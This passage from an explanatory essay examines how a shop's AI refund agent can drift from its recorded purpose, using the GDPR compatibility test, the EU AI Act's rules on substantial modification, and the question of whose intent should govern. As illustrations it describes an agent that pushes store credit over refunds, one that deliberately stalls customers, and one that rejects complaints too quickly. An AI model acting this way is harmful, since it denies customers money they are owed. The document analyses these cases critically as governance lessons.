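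Someone also needs the authority to make the decision. The record lists the two managers as having authority over the purpose and the $200 limit, but it doesn't list anyone who may change the 60-day rule. The reviewer should ask both managers who may change it and add the answer to the record. When the shop drops the rule, it has to remove both instructions that enforce it.

Throughout these 14 months, the agent followed its instructions and the exact wording of its record, but it was failing customers whom the shop had deployed it to help. When following a rule no longer serves its purpose, the purpose is the better guide to what should happen next.

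### How data protection law treats a new purpose

A shop may also want to use its agent for something new. The law has two tests for how far a purpose can change, although neither was designed specifically for agents.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), available on EUR-Lex, requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, to avoid uses incompatible with them, and to be able to demonstrate that it has complied. Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging whether a new use is compatible when the people concerned have not consented to it and no suitable law provides for it. These factors resemble those in the 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, but the GDPR's are binding law.

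Suppose the shop has customers in the EU and wants the refund agent to search two years of conversations for people who complain often, so that the shop can stop selling to them.

| Factor in Article 6(4) | Applied to the list of frequent complainers |
|---|---|
| The link between the old and new purposes | Weak, since the shop collected the data to help people with complaints and would now use it to get rid of them |
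| The context, especially the relationship between the people and the organisation | Customers had to give these details to get their money back |
| The nature of the data | Mostly purchases, but a complaint about a skin cream may reveal a medical condition |
| The possible consequences for the people | They can no longer buy from the shop, even if every complaint was valid |
| Safeguards, such as encryption | Little help, because the shop has to identify each person to refuse their orders |

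The new use would probably fail. A count of which products break most often would probably pass, because the GDPR does not regard further use for statistics as incompatible if suitable safeguards are in place. The list is not exhaustive and gives no weights, so people may disagree about harder cases.

Parts of the GDPR may soon change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments agreed in October 2026 on their position on amending it, and that negotiations come next.

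The compatibility test lets an organisation move from the original purpose to a related one, but it becomes stricter as the effects on people grow. A reviewer could ask the same questions about changes that involve no personal data. The test works only if someone recorded the original purpose precisely.

### Intended purpose and substantial modification

The EU AI Act starts from the provider's intended purpose. In the European Commission's text of Article 3, a change to a system counts as a "substantial modification" if:

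- it happens after the system has gone on the market or into service
- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements
- it affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or modifies the intended purpose that the provider had assessed.

A system that has been substantially modified needs a new assessment. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's staff later use it to evaluate employees for promotion, feed it performance reviews and attendance data, and add a feature that analyses videos. If these changes were not foreseen in the original assessment, they probably count as a substantial modification.

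Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, adjust the scoring weights through the vendor's settings, or receive an update that replaces the underlying model. The classification depends largely on what the provider foresaw, so a provider can reduce the need for later assessments by defining the original scope broadly.

Under the Act, though, a provider that presents a system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, will be taken to intend those uses as well, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes them. The guidelines are a draft and will not bind the courts.

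The Act also assigns responsibility for systems that have been changed. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one by changing its intended purpose, becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. Since July 2026, the first provider's duty to help the new one has explicitly included passing on known limitations and failure modes where these are relevant to compliance, which is the kind of information Ariane 5's engineers lacked. The duty does not apply if the first provider clearly specified that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one.

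The three standards can give quite different answers about the same agent.

| Change to the refund agent | GDPR compatibility test | AI Act | Deployment record |
|---|---|---|---|
| It offers store credit first | No new use of personal data | It still answers refund requests, so the intended purpose is the same | Defeats the purpose |
| It lists frequent complainers so that the shop can refuse their orders | Probably incompatible | Probably not high-risk | Outside the purpose |
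| It ranks people who apply for jobs at the shop | Little to object to, since applicants sent their data for this | High-risk, and the shop becomes the provider | Outside the purpose |

Neither law would have caught the store-credit habit. A shop that complies with both still needs its own record of what it wanted.

The AI Act's test is hard to apply to agents because it compares a system with an assessed baseline, and Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems usually have none. The rule on changing an intended purpose is also written for changes that a person makes, but an agent might begin to do high-risk work without anyone deciding that it should. For example, an office assistant that reads everybody's documents could gradually start sorting job applicants.

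Many small updates can also add up to a large change even if none of them is substantial. Ten edits that each looked harmless may together have given the refund agent a different job. Schnurr thinks routine updates should generally stay outside the rules, and suggests periodic reassessments as a possible safeguard. Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from lenient treatment of updates, are among the companies that gave support or input to the series his paper appeared in, though he says the views are his own. Periodic reassessments would suit a deployment record well. At each one, the shop should compare the current configuration with the one it first approved, as well as with last month's.

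### When the purpose was bad from the start

Another shop might record its agent's purpose as "pay fewer refunds, by asking for more evidence until customers give up," and the agent might do this very well. A reviewer who only compares the agent's behaviour with the recorded purpose would have to conclude that the agent serves its purpose and that nothing needs to change.

The record is still useful here. It shows that the delays were deliberate, so nobody needs to look for a fault in the agent, and it identifies the person who chose the purpose. But to judge that the purpose was wrong, the reviewer needs a standard from outside the record, such as consumer law, the company's own policies, or ordinary ideas about honesty. The reviewer should report the problem to someone with authority over the person who chose the purpose, because reporting it only to that person is unlikely to achieve much.

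Few deployers would state such a purpose frankly. They would more likely write "reduce avoidable refunds", which could describe the aim of a fair shop or a dishonest one. A reviewer can look for clues in the rest of the record, such as a target for abandoned complaints or the lack of a way for customers to object.

A purpose can also be bad without anyone meaning harm. The refund agent's purpose is to settle valid complaints within a day, which might be a mistake for faults that an expert has to inspect. To meet this deadline, the agent could refuse these complaints too quickly. The shop's managers may not have thought of this, and once they do, they should change the purpose instead of praising the agent for its speed.

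### Whose intent should govern

When an agent's original purpose no longer fits, the people who deployed it, the people who own it now, and the people it affects may all want different things from it, and no record can settle that dispute by itself.

The case for keeping the original deployers' purpose is that it is the only one that was fixed before anybody knew how the agent would behave. If later managers can replace it freely, they can excuse any failure by rewriting the purpose to match. A manager who learns that the agent has been offering credit first could write "keep revenue in the business" in the purpose field, and the next reviewer would find nothing wrong. But the original deployers could not foresee everything, and they may have left years ago and no longer live with the results of their decision. If the shop treated their wishes as permanent, it would be in the same position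 as the Ariane 5 developers, who ran something because an earlier team had needed it.

The present owner, meaning whoever now has the authority to set the agent's purpose, has the stronger claim to decide what it should do next, because the owner bears the consequences of its mistakes and is accountable for them. The AI Act similarly treats whoever changes a system's purpose as its provider, which makes them responsible for the result. A new purpose could still be used to rewrite history, but the shop can limit that danger by applying it only from the day someone with authority signs it. The 130 conversations that went against the old purpose would then still count as failures.

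The people affected usually had no part in either decision. Copty and colleagues' ranking of intent sources leaves them out. Leaving out customers' requests is sensible, but that doesn't mean their interests should count for nothing. The GDPR gives people some protection. The organisation still decides what it wants to use data for, but whether it may go ahead depends partly on its relationship with those people and the consequences for them.

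Much of the dispute disappears once reviewers separate what the agent did from what it should do next. The fair standard for its past actions is the purpose in force at the time. The current owner decides what it should do from now on, within limits that protect the people it affects.

Even then, people can disagree about how much the original intent should count. Suppose a new customer service manager wants the agent to offer credit first from next month, which the original deployers rejected on principle because they expected customers to take it as a refusal. Someone who gives great weight to the original intent would say that the principle binds the new manager, while someone who puts the present owner first would say that it binds only those who agreed to it. The more persuasive view is that the manager may overrule the earlier decision but has to address the reason for it. If customers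 turn out to prefer credit and know that they can have the money, the old objection no longer applies. If the manager only wants to keep more revenue, the objection is as strong as it was in 2024, and customers who are owed money can still raise it after everyone who wrote the record has left.
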